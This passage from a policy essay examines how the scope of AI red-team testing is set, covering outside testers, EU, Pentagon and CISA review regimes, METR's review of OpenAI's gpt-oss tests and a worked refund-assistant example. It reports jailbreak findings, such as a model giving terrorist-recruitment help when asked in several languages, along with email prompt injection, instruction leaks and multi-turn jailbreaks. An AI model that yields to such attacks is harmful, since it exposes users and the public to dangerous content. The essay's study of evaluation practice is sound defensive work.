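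CSET makes no such request, but it explains why two honest authors would write different scopes. Companies with commercial products may worry most about false answers or content that regulations ban. Security agencies may be more interested in harm to a whole society, and their concerns drove earlier red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The difference has narrowed at the largest AI companies, which now test for biological and cyber misuse themselves. Chowdhury and her co-authors think the neglected harms are now the everyday ones. They want evaluations to cover things like reliability, accessibility and effects on people's work, while IAPS wrote mainly about catastrophic misuse. Letting outsiders write the scope therefore still requires choosing which outsiders, because they would disagree about what is missing.

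*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the most familiar argument, that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts and drug firms can't approve their own drugs. But drug firms commonly design and pay for their own trials, and a regulator then decides whether the results are good enough. The drug comparison therefore supports independent approval without showing that an outsider must write the plan.

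### What seven companies allowed uninvited testers to do

Some outsiders can test a product without an invitation because it is already on sale. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated such testers in early 2024. Its authors came from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere, and some had done this kind of testing themselves.

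The terms of service for popular AI systems banned many of the things a red team does, such as jailbreaking a model. The companies meant these rules for abusers, but the rules also applied to researchers, and a company could close an account without giving a reason. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports known suspensions of public-interest researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account after tests that showed what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

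Some companies offered a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. These promises mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account, and Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

A ban in the terms of service works much like an exclusion in a scope, except that it applies to people the company never hired. Longpre and colleagues also describe subtler effects. Researchers who feared a bad reaction might study text when images would have been more revealing. Outsiders also tended to choose targets they could reach, so much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

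The policies are public, so anyone can check them. Their effects on researchers are harder to measure because the evidence comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead anyway. The authors were also campaigning for stronger protection at the time.

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after it received a draft of the review. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, report that Anthropic later began paying rewards for new jailbreaks that work across many requests in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Cohere permitted deliberate stress testing if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta still kept sole discretion. The brief mentions no new protection at Google, Inflection or Midjourney, and reports comprehensive protection at none of the seven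 companies.

The larger changes since then concern testers whom companies invite. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations with "employee-like" privileges, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with Accenture to build an evaluation practice. The paper also mentions tensions over what such evaluators may publish. An embedded evaluator sees far more than an uninvited tester would under any safe harbor. But the arrangement does little for an outsider who wants to test something the company would rather not examine, and even Anthropic's rewards go to people who find the kinds of flaw it has listed.

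### Three public exercises

There have been some trials of independent scopes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper from October 2025, describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. Chowdhury co-wrote the paper, which argues for more such exercises.

| | NIST pilot | CAMLIS security conference | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 457 people living in the United States | A team from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | 54 specialists from nine countries, then 308 people online |
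| Targets | Three language models | Systems from four companies that applied to take part | Four language models |
| Who defined the harms | NIST, through three scenarios | NIST, through six risk categories | The organisers and the 54 specialists together |

The NIST pilot was open to any adult resident. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant produce errors or nonsensical trips, and a film guide reveal spoilers. They were numerous and varied, but they had no say in which harms to test.

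The CAMLIS testers didn't choose the harms, but they had to assess whether NIST's risk categories were useful. Some were too vague, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The testers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, shared information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

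The Singapore exercise gave its testers more control. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in workshops before the testing and picked the three most pressing kinds of bias in each country. They started from an existing bias benchmark, but India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance. The testers then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, rather than posing as attackers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 failures the testers submitted in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 submitted online, about 60% in each case.

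Testers got 86.1% of the accepted in-person failures from a single message, but the organisers had designed the scoring to encourage this. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted failures, and English prompts produced the rest. IMDA attributes this split partly to how well the testers knew each language.

The exercises can't show whether outsiders find different problems or only more of them, because no builder's team tested the same systems for the same length of time. Suppose a company's team and an outside team each found 40 flaws in one model. If 35 were the same, the outsiders would mostly have confirmed the company's work, but if only 5 were, the company's scope would have a serious gap.

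Outsiders probably added most in Singapore, where they helped define the harms to test. People from India put caste prejudice on the list before anyone attacked a model, and a company might have left it off. A company would probably list help with joining a terrorist group. The CAMLIS team found a new way to get that help from a model, through four languages, but a company with Telugu speakers on its staff might have found it too. The evidence from Singapore comes from the organisers, however, and a company could run similar workshops itself.

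### Outsiders' own interests

A researcher who gets a shop's chatbot to explain how to make a bomb will attract more attention than one who finds that its refund limit held. Competitions can also favor failures, because they score participants on how many they produce. An outsider who wants publicity is therefore likely to put vivid harms into a scope and leave out dull ones.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. Ee and colleagues ask developers to supply outsiders with resources, but recognize that this could create the same problem. They suggest public funding or publicly provided computing power to avoid it.

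Public sponsors have interests as well. The companies tested in the CAMLIS exercise had not set its risk categories, but the organisers' finished report never came out. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED it was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report never appeared and hints at a political reason but doesn't claim to know it.

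The Singapore exercise had a milder conflict of interest. AI Singapore, the country's partner institute, also built one of the four models tested. Nothing in the report suggests that this affected the findings, but a builder's employee in that position would expect to be questioned about it.

The most awkward problem for the blind-spot argument is that outsiders may favour the same risks as builders. Chowdhury and her co-authors report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about which AI risks matter. An outsider who shares the builder's ideas will tend to omit the same risks from the scope. The paper's proposals could also bring business to organisations that evaluate AI systems, and some of its authors work for such organisations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* similarly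 argues against self-evaluation and then offers its own method as the remedy.

Proponents can accept that outsiders have interests of their own. Chowdhury and her co-authors treat bias as something to expect and manage, as forensic science has learned to do, and the written plan is partly a safeguard against it. A stronger reply is that an outsider's interests usually differ from the builder's. A security firm hoping for headlines has no reason to drop the shop's two working attack paths and would probably begin with them. Outside scoping works best when it adds to the builder's scope, because one evaluator's pet risk then takes some testing time but removes nothing from the list. If the outsider's scope replaced the builder's, an evaluator who cared only about biological weapons could leave the refund tool untested, and nobody would use what the shop's staff know about the tool's last failure.

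## The case for a builder's draft approved by an independent reviewer

If the shop staff who built a refund tool draft the scope and an independent reviewer approves it, the test can use what the staff know about the tool, and the reviewer can object to what they leave out. The test can't start until the shop and the reviewer agree on each omission. The reviewer doesn't need to know the tool as well as the staff do, but has to recognise a weak reason for leaving something out.

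EU financial authorities and the US Department of Defense already divide the work in roughly this way. The US government's cybersecurity agency and American financial auditors handle the same problem differently. None of their rules were written for AI red teams, but AI companies could borrow a good deal from them.

### How European banks get a scope approved

The closest match is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer systems of financial firms. It requires some firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the firm's most likely attackers and attack the live systems its customers use. Under Article 26, reprinted in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, the firm assesses which of its critical or important functions the test needs to cover, and the authorities validate that assessment.

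*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for the same kind of test. They apply to the EU's systemically important banks, to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, and to various other large firms, unless the authority finds that a test isn't justified.

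A small "control team", made up mostly of the firm's own staff, prepares a scope document, and the firm's management body approves it. The document lists every function the firm has identified as critical or important and gives the firm's reasons for including or leaving out each one. For each function included, it also names the computer systems involved and sets preliminary "flags", the targets that testers will try to reach. When choosing functions, the firm must consider how a failure would affect the financial sector as well as its own business.

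The document then goes to test managers, officials who oversee the test for the authority. The authority approves it if it is complete and would lead to an "appropriate and effective" test. The regulation has no separate procedure for disputes. A firm that disagrees still has to satisfy the authority, because work on the attack scenarios starts only after approval. A firm whose test breaks the rules can also lose the official attestation that the test took place.

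Outside specialists now study who might attack the firm and how, and propose scenarios. The control team's leader picks at least three after considering the specialists' recommendation and the test managers' views. The authority approves the resulting report. The testers write an attack plan and, once the control team and the authority have approved it, attack for at least 12 weeks.

The firm remains in charge of safety. The control team assesses the risks to live systems, its leader can suspend the test if it threatens data or essential services, and testers may not add systems to the scope without authorisation. This arrangement addresses the worry that outsiders will damage systems, which defenders of builder-written scopes raise. An official can insist that the firm test a function but cannot run the attack.

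The weak point is that the firm writes the list of functions itself. If it doesn't recognise a function as critical, it doesn't have to explain leaving it out. The authority could spot the gap and withhold approval, but the regulation doesn't require it to draw up its own list for comparison. The outside specialists arrive too late to help much, because they propose scenarios for functions already in scope. If they found that an excluded function was the most likely target, the control team's leader and the test managers could agree to change the plan, but they wouldn't have to.

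### Who approves the Pentagon's test plans

Before the US military commits to a major weapon, it holds an operational test, a field trial under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. The Army, Navy and other services prepare the test plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the test may not begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has approved the plans and their funding as adequate in writing.

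Employees of the company that made the weapon may not help conduct the trial, except in jobs they would also do when the weapon is in combat. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. These rules are stricter than the EU's, which let a bank's own staff choose among the scenarios. But the service that drafts the plan usually wants the weapon, so it also has reason to prefer an easy test.

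The Director has strong formal protection against pressure from the services. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent. The President may remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The staff can see any Defense Department record the Director considers necessary, and the Director can raise a concern directly with the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission.

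If the Director rejects a plan, the trial is delayed. After a trial, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't move beyond low-rate production, the early, limited stage of manufacturing, until Congress has that report. The Secretary may attach comments to it but may not change it. But the report doesn't have to be favourable, so the Secretary can go ahead with the weapon despite the Director's objections once Congress has received them.

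There is some evidence that this oversight improves the plans. A late-1990s National Academies Press study reported that the services had traditionally put little emphasis on test plans. Evaluations by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, supported the claim that test design improved under the Director, and in 1997 the office strongly endorsed independent review and approval. This is the judgement of experienced auditors from nearly thirty years ago, not a comparison of tests with and without a reviewer. The legal basis remains, and DOT&E's *Legislation* web page lists both statutes.

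### Exclusions that expire, and opinions that auditors withhold

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a different approach and made exclusions temporary. Its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. These policies specify which government systems the public may test for flaws, and give testers a safe harbor like the one Longpre and colleagues wanted from AI companies.

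Each agency wrote its own policy and chose its first scope, which had to include at least one live internet-facing system. It then had to add at least one more every 90 days. After two years, in September 2022, all its internet-facing systems had to be in scope, including any that staff had put online by accident. Any new system came into scope at launch.

CISA (2019) didn't start with one policy covering everything because it expected that to be "an unrealistic starting place for most agencies". The 90-day steps gave agencies practice in handling reports but would not have produced much coverage. An agency that began with one system in March 2021 and added one at each deadline would have had seven in scope by late August 2022. It would then have had about ten days to add the rest, so most of the coverage would have come from the final deadline.

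CISA checks the published policies rather than approving each scope in advance. It also reviews agencies' plans for reaching full coverage and may act against agencies that don't comply. For the first two years, an agency could freely leave systems out. After that, it had few grounds for excluding one, and the system's importance was not one of them. The main exception is a vendor's system, which an agency may include only if the vendor agrees to the testing.

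An agency can meet CISA's directive even if no one tests its systems, and its policy can still forbid particular methods. Full coverage under the directive therefore permits testing but does not provide a test plan.

Financial audits in the United States don't need a separate reviewer to approve their scope, because the auditor decides which records to examine. If the company withholds something important, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which identifies the gap, or decline to give an opinion. Nobody forces the company to hand over more records, but it usually has good reason to, because shareholders and lenders expect a clean opinion. An AI company that received a qualified red-team report would feel less pressure to give testers more access unless its customers or insurers asked for a clean one.

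### A scoping review, step by step

An AI builder could combine these rules into one scoping review before testing starts. The refund assistant is small enough to show how the review would work.

The shop first lists every exclusion with its reason, as a bank does under the EU rules. Suppose it leaves out the payroll system because a mistake could stop people's wages, and the payment processor because that company hasn't consented. It also leaves out the clerk who can raise the refund limit, because it thinks nobody would bother to trick her. The first reason concerns safety and the second concerns the law, but the third is only a guess about attackers.

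Before reading that list, the reviewer learns what the assistant can do and which people can override it, then drafts attack paths, the ways a thief might get money or addresses out of the shop. The EU's outside specialists do similar work, but only after the authority has approved the scope. Doing it earlier means the results can change the scope. It also helps the reviewer notice omissions, because a reviewer who has already read the shop's list will tend to argue about the items on it and forget to ask what is missing.

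The reviewer's picture of the system also comes from the shop, so if the shop's description doesn't mention the clerk, the reviewer may not think of her either. The Pentagon's Director avoids this problem through a right to see any record. The shop's reviewer would need similar access on a smaller scale, such as the refund logs and an hour with the people who handle complaints.

The reviewer and the shop then compare their documents. If the reviewer drew a path through the clerk and the shop's draft never mentioned her, the shop has to add her to the test or explain why it left her out. None of the four regimes includes this comparison, and it may be the most useful part of the procedure because it is the only part that reveals what the shop left out without saying so.

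The usefulness of the review depends on how differently the reviewer thinks from the builders. In the earlier example of twenty attack paths, the shop leaves out the only two that work. If the reviewer has an even chance of thinking of each one, and the two chances are independent, there is a 75% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer shares most of the shop's assumptions and has only a 10% chance with each, the figure drops to 19%, and more formal authority would not make up for the difference.

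Next, the reviewer decides whether to accept each exclusion, refuse it, or have the testers use a substitute. The power to refuse comes from the EU authorities and the Pentagon's Director, who can both block a test.

The danger to people's wages is a good reason not to attack the live payroll system, but the testers could still attack a copy. The "leg-up" in the EU rules could be another substitute. When testers get stuck, the firm gives them information or access so that they can continue from the next stage. The shop could lend the testers a login with the clerk's powers, and they could find out what a thief would do with it without deceiving the clerk. Under the US statute, an assessment that relies only on computer modelling, simulation or documents doesn't count as an operational test. By that standard, a meeting in which the shop's engineers talk through an attack on payroll would not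 replace the attack.

The reviewer has to accept the exclusion of the payment processor, because the shop can't consent to testing on another company's behalf. An accepted exclusion can still have an end date, as under CISA's directive. For example, a lack of time before launch may be a fair reason for an exclusion at first but a poor one six months later.

The reviewer also reserves some testing time for paths that nobody listed. The shop's reviewer might insist on two of the ten days. A tester who follows an odd refund somewhere unexpected could then keep going, within the agreed safety limits, without an argument about scope creep. The EU rules set a partial precedent. They allow but don't require a firm to base one of its scenarios on a speculative future threat. After the main attack, the firm's defenders and the testers also work together on problems they found and, where relevant,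 on issues they couldn't test earlier. Similarly, under CISA's guidance, someone who tests a permitted system and finds that it exposes data from a forbidden one may still report it.

Finally, the report says what the test left out and why. A bank's summary report to the authority has to explain why the test included some functions and excluded others. The Pentagon's Director reports to Congress every year on waivers of the test plans and deviations from them, and also produces an unclassified version. For an AI product whose users rely on the results, at least a summary would have to be public. It could describe a dangerous gap in general terms ("one payment system, for lack of consent") without showing attackers where it is.

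### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The closest precedent in AI is the outside review of the gpt-oss experiments, in which OpenAI tried to retrain its own model to reach the "High" threshold. METR, one of the reviewers, gave its advice while OpenAI could still change the experiments.

METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI had already limited the recommendations to better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities (elicitation) or additional evaluations. Each had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

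METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. The table shows how many OpenAI implemented by METR's count.

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine. The difference is probably the remaining urgent item, on OpenAI's thresholds, which METR classed as only partially addressed.

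Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in every one of four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so METR thought that this one test might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated ProtocolQA scores and re-ran all the models. It also trained the adversarial version of gpt-oss on laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. In its model card, the technical document it publishes with a model, OpenAI also lists among its responses to reviewers a new evaluation with three questions on each of 52 procedures that aren't available online. All the models scored below 36.4%, the mark that OpenAI took from its human experts. These changes concerned the experiment's central question, so the review improved the experiment.

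In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined three recommendations but doesn't say which reviewer made them. The first was to use the best of several attempts in every evaluation, and OpenAI expected little gain from that. The second was to measure how far an open model could fill in for a closed one that refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little. The third was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. By its own count, OpenAI turned down eight of METR's recommendations. It told METR why in each case, but the public hasn't seen most of the reasons.

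METR could not check the thresholds themselves. It asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, and OpenAI described "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiments drew out what the model could do, but not whether a given score should have counted as High.

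The review left out other matters because OpenAI had not asked about them. METR did not consider whether releasing the model was a good idea. The experiments covered two of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI tracks, but not AI self-improvement. They also assumed an attacker with limited resources. METR's example of a case outside this threat model is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on. In a scoping review, OpenAI would have had to list each exclusion with a reason, and METR could have rejected some of the exclusions. I would expect a reviewer to press hardest on the start-up, since anyone can download the model.

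METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI, which treats such drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the reference.

So METR had the right timing and useful access, but it could only advise. It also reviewed the method of an experiment whose subject OpenAI had chosen, whereas a scoping reviewer would ask what else OpenAI should have tested. Transluce's review of the coverage of OpenAI's evaluations came closer to that question.

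### Delay, scarce reviewers and routine approval

Approval takes time. An EU bank has up to six months after the authority's notice to submit its scope document. Gathering threat intelligence typically takes about four weeks, and the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. A bank that took all six months would finish the attack nearly ten months after the notice, even if the authority approved every document the day it arrived. An AI company that releases several models a year couldn't follow that timetable for each of them.

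But much of that time goes on the bank's own preparations, and an AI builder could start the review while developing the system. OpenAI acted on some of METR's advice within weeks. For a product as small as the refund assistant, the reviewer might need a day to draft attack paths and another to go through the shop's list. Later versions would take less time, provided the reviewer checked what had changed. An early review also puts less pressure on the reviewer, who would otherwise be the last obstacle before launch.

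The cost of a scoping review is harder to justify from the shop's point of view. Testing the attack that exposes customers' addresses costs $10,000 and prevents an expected $20,000 of harm, only $3,000 of it to the shop. If a scoping review costs $5,000, it pays for itself, counting everyone's losses, when it has at least an even chance of adding one such path to the test. Counting only its own losses, the shop would lose money on both the review and the test, so it would probably not buy either unless somebody else required it.

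Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Under the EU rules, a bank's external red team should have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each, but exceptions are allowed because some firms may not find such people. The European Commission limits how many documents the authorities have to validate, to avoid overburdening them. Chowdhury and her co-authors report that the pool in AI is small too. One reviewer can serve several builders, because drafting attack paths takes much less time than carrying them out. But a security firm shouldn't review a scope and then sell the testing, because every exclusion it refused would increase its fee. The EU rules address a similar problem by separating the staff who propose scenarios from the testers, even when they work for the same company.

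The US statute entitles the Director to sufficient staff, and the President's budget has to show the office's funding separately. This lets Congress see cuts, though it doesn't prevent them.

It is hard to say how often approval becomes routine, because the legal texts can't show it and the EU regulation doesn't require authorities to publish their refusals. Approval could become routine because a reviewer who deals with the same builder every few months faces an argument only when refusing, and because builders learn which reasons reviewers accept. An authority that has to decide whether a document is "complete" may end up checking only that every field is filled in. Routine approval could be worse than no approval, because people would trust a test more if an independent reviewer had endorsed it.

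The reviewer's own list of attack paths leaves a record that others can check. If a reviewer goes through ten scopes without raising any path that the builder missed, a third party could read the lists to find out whether the builder was very thorough or the reviewer had stopped trying. The Director's annual report on waivers serves a similar purpose, since Congress can ask about a service that repeatedly receives waivers.

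A refusal must also have consequences for the builder. A bank that ignores the authority breaks the law, and an armed service can't hold its trial without the Director's signature. An AI company that hired a reviewer voluntarily could drop the review and release the product anyway. Unless a law gave the reviewer more power, the company's main reason to accept a refusal would be that the reviewer could publish it, but under an agreement like METR's the reviewer would need the company's permission to publish.

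## Whether reasonable exclusions remove the worst attack paths

A reviewer who can refuse exclusions still has to decide which ones to refuse, and most come with a sensible reason. For example, a company is right to keep testers away from its live payroll system. But a sensible exclusion can remove the most dangerous attack path from the test, because many of the usual reasons for exclusions have nothing to do with how much damage an attack would do.

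### Seven common exclusions

| What the scope leaves out | Usual reason | Attack path that may go untested |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party components | The supplier has not consented, or tests its own product | An attack that enters through the supplier's part and does its damage in the builder's |
| Trusted staff | Colleagues are reliable, and deceiving them is unpleasant | An administrator who abuses their access, or takes a bribe |
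| Live data and systems | A mistake could hurt real customers | A flaw that exists only in the live version |
| Rare attackers | Few people have the skill or the motive | The attack with the largest loss |
| Harms that another team handles | Two teams would do the same work | A harm that each team thinks the other is testing |
| Harms that nobody can measure yet | A test would have no clear result | Slow harm spread over many people |
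| The test environment | Nothing in it can reach the outside world | Damage that the test itself causes |

Consent and customer safety limit what testers may do, but they don't make an attack less likely. A thief can attack a payment processor without the permission that testers need. A builder who excludes something from the scope for these reasons still carries the risk of an attack on it.

Excluding an attack because staff are trusted or such attackers are rare relies on a forecast that the attack is unlikely. Even if the forecast is correct, it can be a poor reason for the exclusion when the loss would be large enough.

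A scope can safely leave out a harm if another team tests for it before launch, and a reviewer can check by asking for that team's results. An exclusion is harder to dispute when the builder says that nobody can measure the harm, since testers who can't tell success from failure will bring back little more than anecdotes. But such an exclusion can persist for a long time, because a company has little reason to develop a test for something that none of its scopes include.

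Builders rarely list the test environment as an exclusion. They think of it as the place where testing happens, so nobody has to justify leaving it out of scope.

### Six attack paths on the refund assistant

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop lists six ways its refund assistant could go wrong in the coming year and estimates the probability and cost of each.

| Attack path | In scope? | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
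|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes | 0.30 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Leak of the assistant's standing instructions | Yes | 0.40 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Offensive reply | Yes | 0.50 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Refund abuse by customers | Yes | 0.20 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Hidden instructions in an email | No | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Rogue administrator | No | 0.01 | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |

The shop has a defensible reason for each exclusion. It leaves out hidden instructions because its language model supplier already trains the model to resist them. It leaves out the rogue administrator because it trusts its administrators and doesn't want testers trying to corrupt them.

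The scope covers four of the six paths, but those four carry only $23,000 of the $173,000 expected annual loss, so even a perfect red team with this scope could cut the total by no more than 13%. If the shop removes 90% of the risk on the paths it tested, it cuts the expected loss by $20,700 a year, or 12%.

A reviewer should reject the exclusion of hidden instructions. The assistant's job is to read emails from strangers, so any stranger can try this attack. The supplier tests its model, but not the shop's refund tool or the check on large payments, which determine how much a successful attack would cost. The shop also needs the supplier's permission for the jailbreak tests, so it can ask for both at once. If the tests include this path and fixes are again 90% successful, the total expected loss falls by 64%. If the shop can afford to test only four paths, it could drop the leak of the standing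 instructions instead, and the tests would still cover 70% of the expected loss.

Excluding the rogue administrator is harder to judge. Testers can't find out whether a particular employee will turn dishonest, and trying to bribe one would be a bad idea. As with the clerk, though, they could borrow an administrator's login and see how much money it lets them move. A reviewer might accept excluding the person if the shop tests the login.

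These figures are estimates, and nobody knows the yearly probability of a rogue administrator to within a factor of two. Even so, the excluded paths would still account for more than half the expected loss unless the shop had overestimated both of them by a factor of more than six. A larger problem is that the people who wrote the scope also made the estimates. A manager who finds the email attack far-fetched might put its probability at one in a thousand, which would make its expected loss $2,000 and the exclusion seem reasonable. The reviewer therefore has to ask where each probability came from as well as check the multiplication.

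The shop's experience won't correct the estimates quickly. If the paths are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the tested paths causes trouble in a given year, and a 6% chance that either of the two excluded paths does. After ten years, the shop would more likely than not have had no trouble from the excluded paths. Its staff would remember many jailbreaks and rude replies, all of the kind they had been testing for, and would reasonably think the scope was about right.

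### How scopes narrow without a decision

The shop at least considered each path before excluding it. Two interview studies suggest that working red teams often omit attack paths less deliberately.

The 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* worked in or close to red teaming in China. Eleven described red teaming as starting after the software has been built, and four as happening just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix, and the people who would have to fix it don't welcome the news. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win, because it would save trouble later. Another tester's team attacked weather prediction software and got far enough to pause the sensors that fed it. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought might do well on social media, but later grew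 angry and ordered the attacks to stop.

In these cases the scope narrowed after testing began, because of what the testers were finding. A reviewer who had approved the original scope would not learn of the change unless the builder was required to report it.

Other exclusions were less obvious. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. His manager also told the testers to avoid attacks already documented online, because he assumed the engineers had fixed those. This excluded the attacks a lazy attacker would try first, though nobody had confirmed the fixes. A university researcher saw a similar effect in testers who work alongside the developers. They know how the model was trained, so they tend to look for flaws there.

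These are personal accounts, and the researchers didn't check them against the companies' records. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and the researchers recruited some of them through other participants. The study is good evidence that scopes can narrow in these ways, but it can't show how often they do.

Testers working outside companies can end up with a narrower scope because they borrow their materials. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Ten reused existing collections and took on someone else's categories of harm along with the prompts. They often had a good scientific reason, since using the same prompts as earlier papers makes the results comparable. One participant called his set representative because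 it had examples from every category in a published list of risks, but the set could still miss risks that the list leaves out.

People who chose what to test themselves also left things out. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought they were the most important and most straightforward, and he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another, building a set of prompts about social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

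The largest gap was that 19 of the 22 participants tested only single messages, although a model that refuses a request outright may comply if the user builds up to it over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the findings apply mainly to academic research. Companies may do better, but few agreed to talk.

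If the shop bought a testing tool built on such a collection, jailbreaks and offensive replies would be in scope by default. The shop would also have excluded attacks by a rogue administrator without anyone having thought about it, because a list of prompts can't contain them.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's five criteria

After something goes wrong, a scope can fairly be judged by whether its writers could have seen the attack path at the time, and whether their reason for leaving it out dealt with the danger. If only later events revealed the path, criticising the scope for missing it is hindsight.

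OpenAI's decision on persuasion is a useful test, because the company published its reasons. OpenAI's earlier framework for dangerous capabilities tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company replaced it with a version in which persuasion no longer appears as a category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

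- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could have achieved the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
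- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and to investigate influence operations, and it supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Under the earlier classification, OpenAI argued that the harm was too small for this framework and that others were handling it.

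In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He points to the company's earlier "Critical" threshold, which covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. He also put the question to OpenAI's own model, o3, and its output recommended restoring persuasion at least as an area of research.

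Fourteen months later, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the most thorough measurements so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Most returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

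| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

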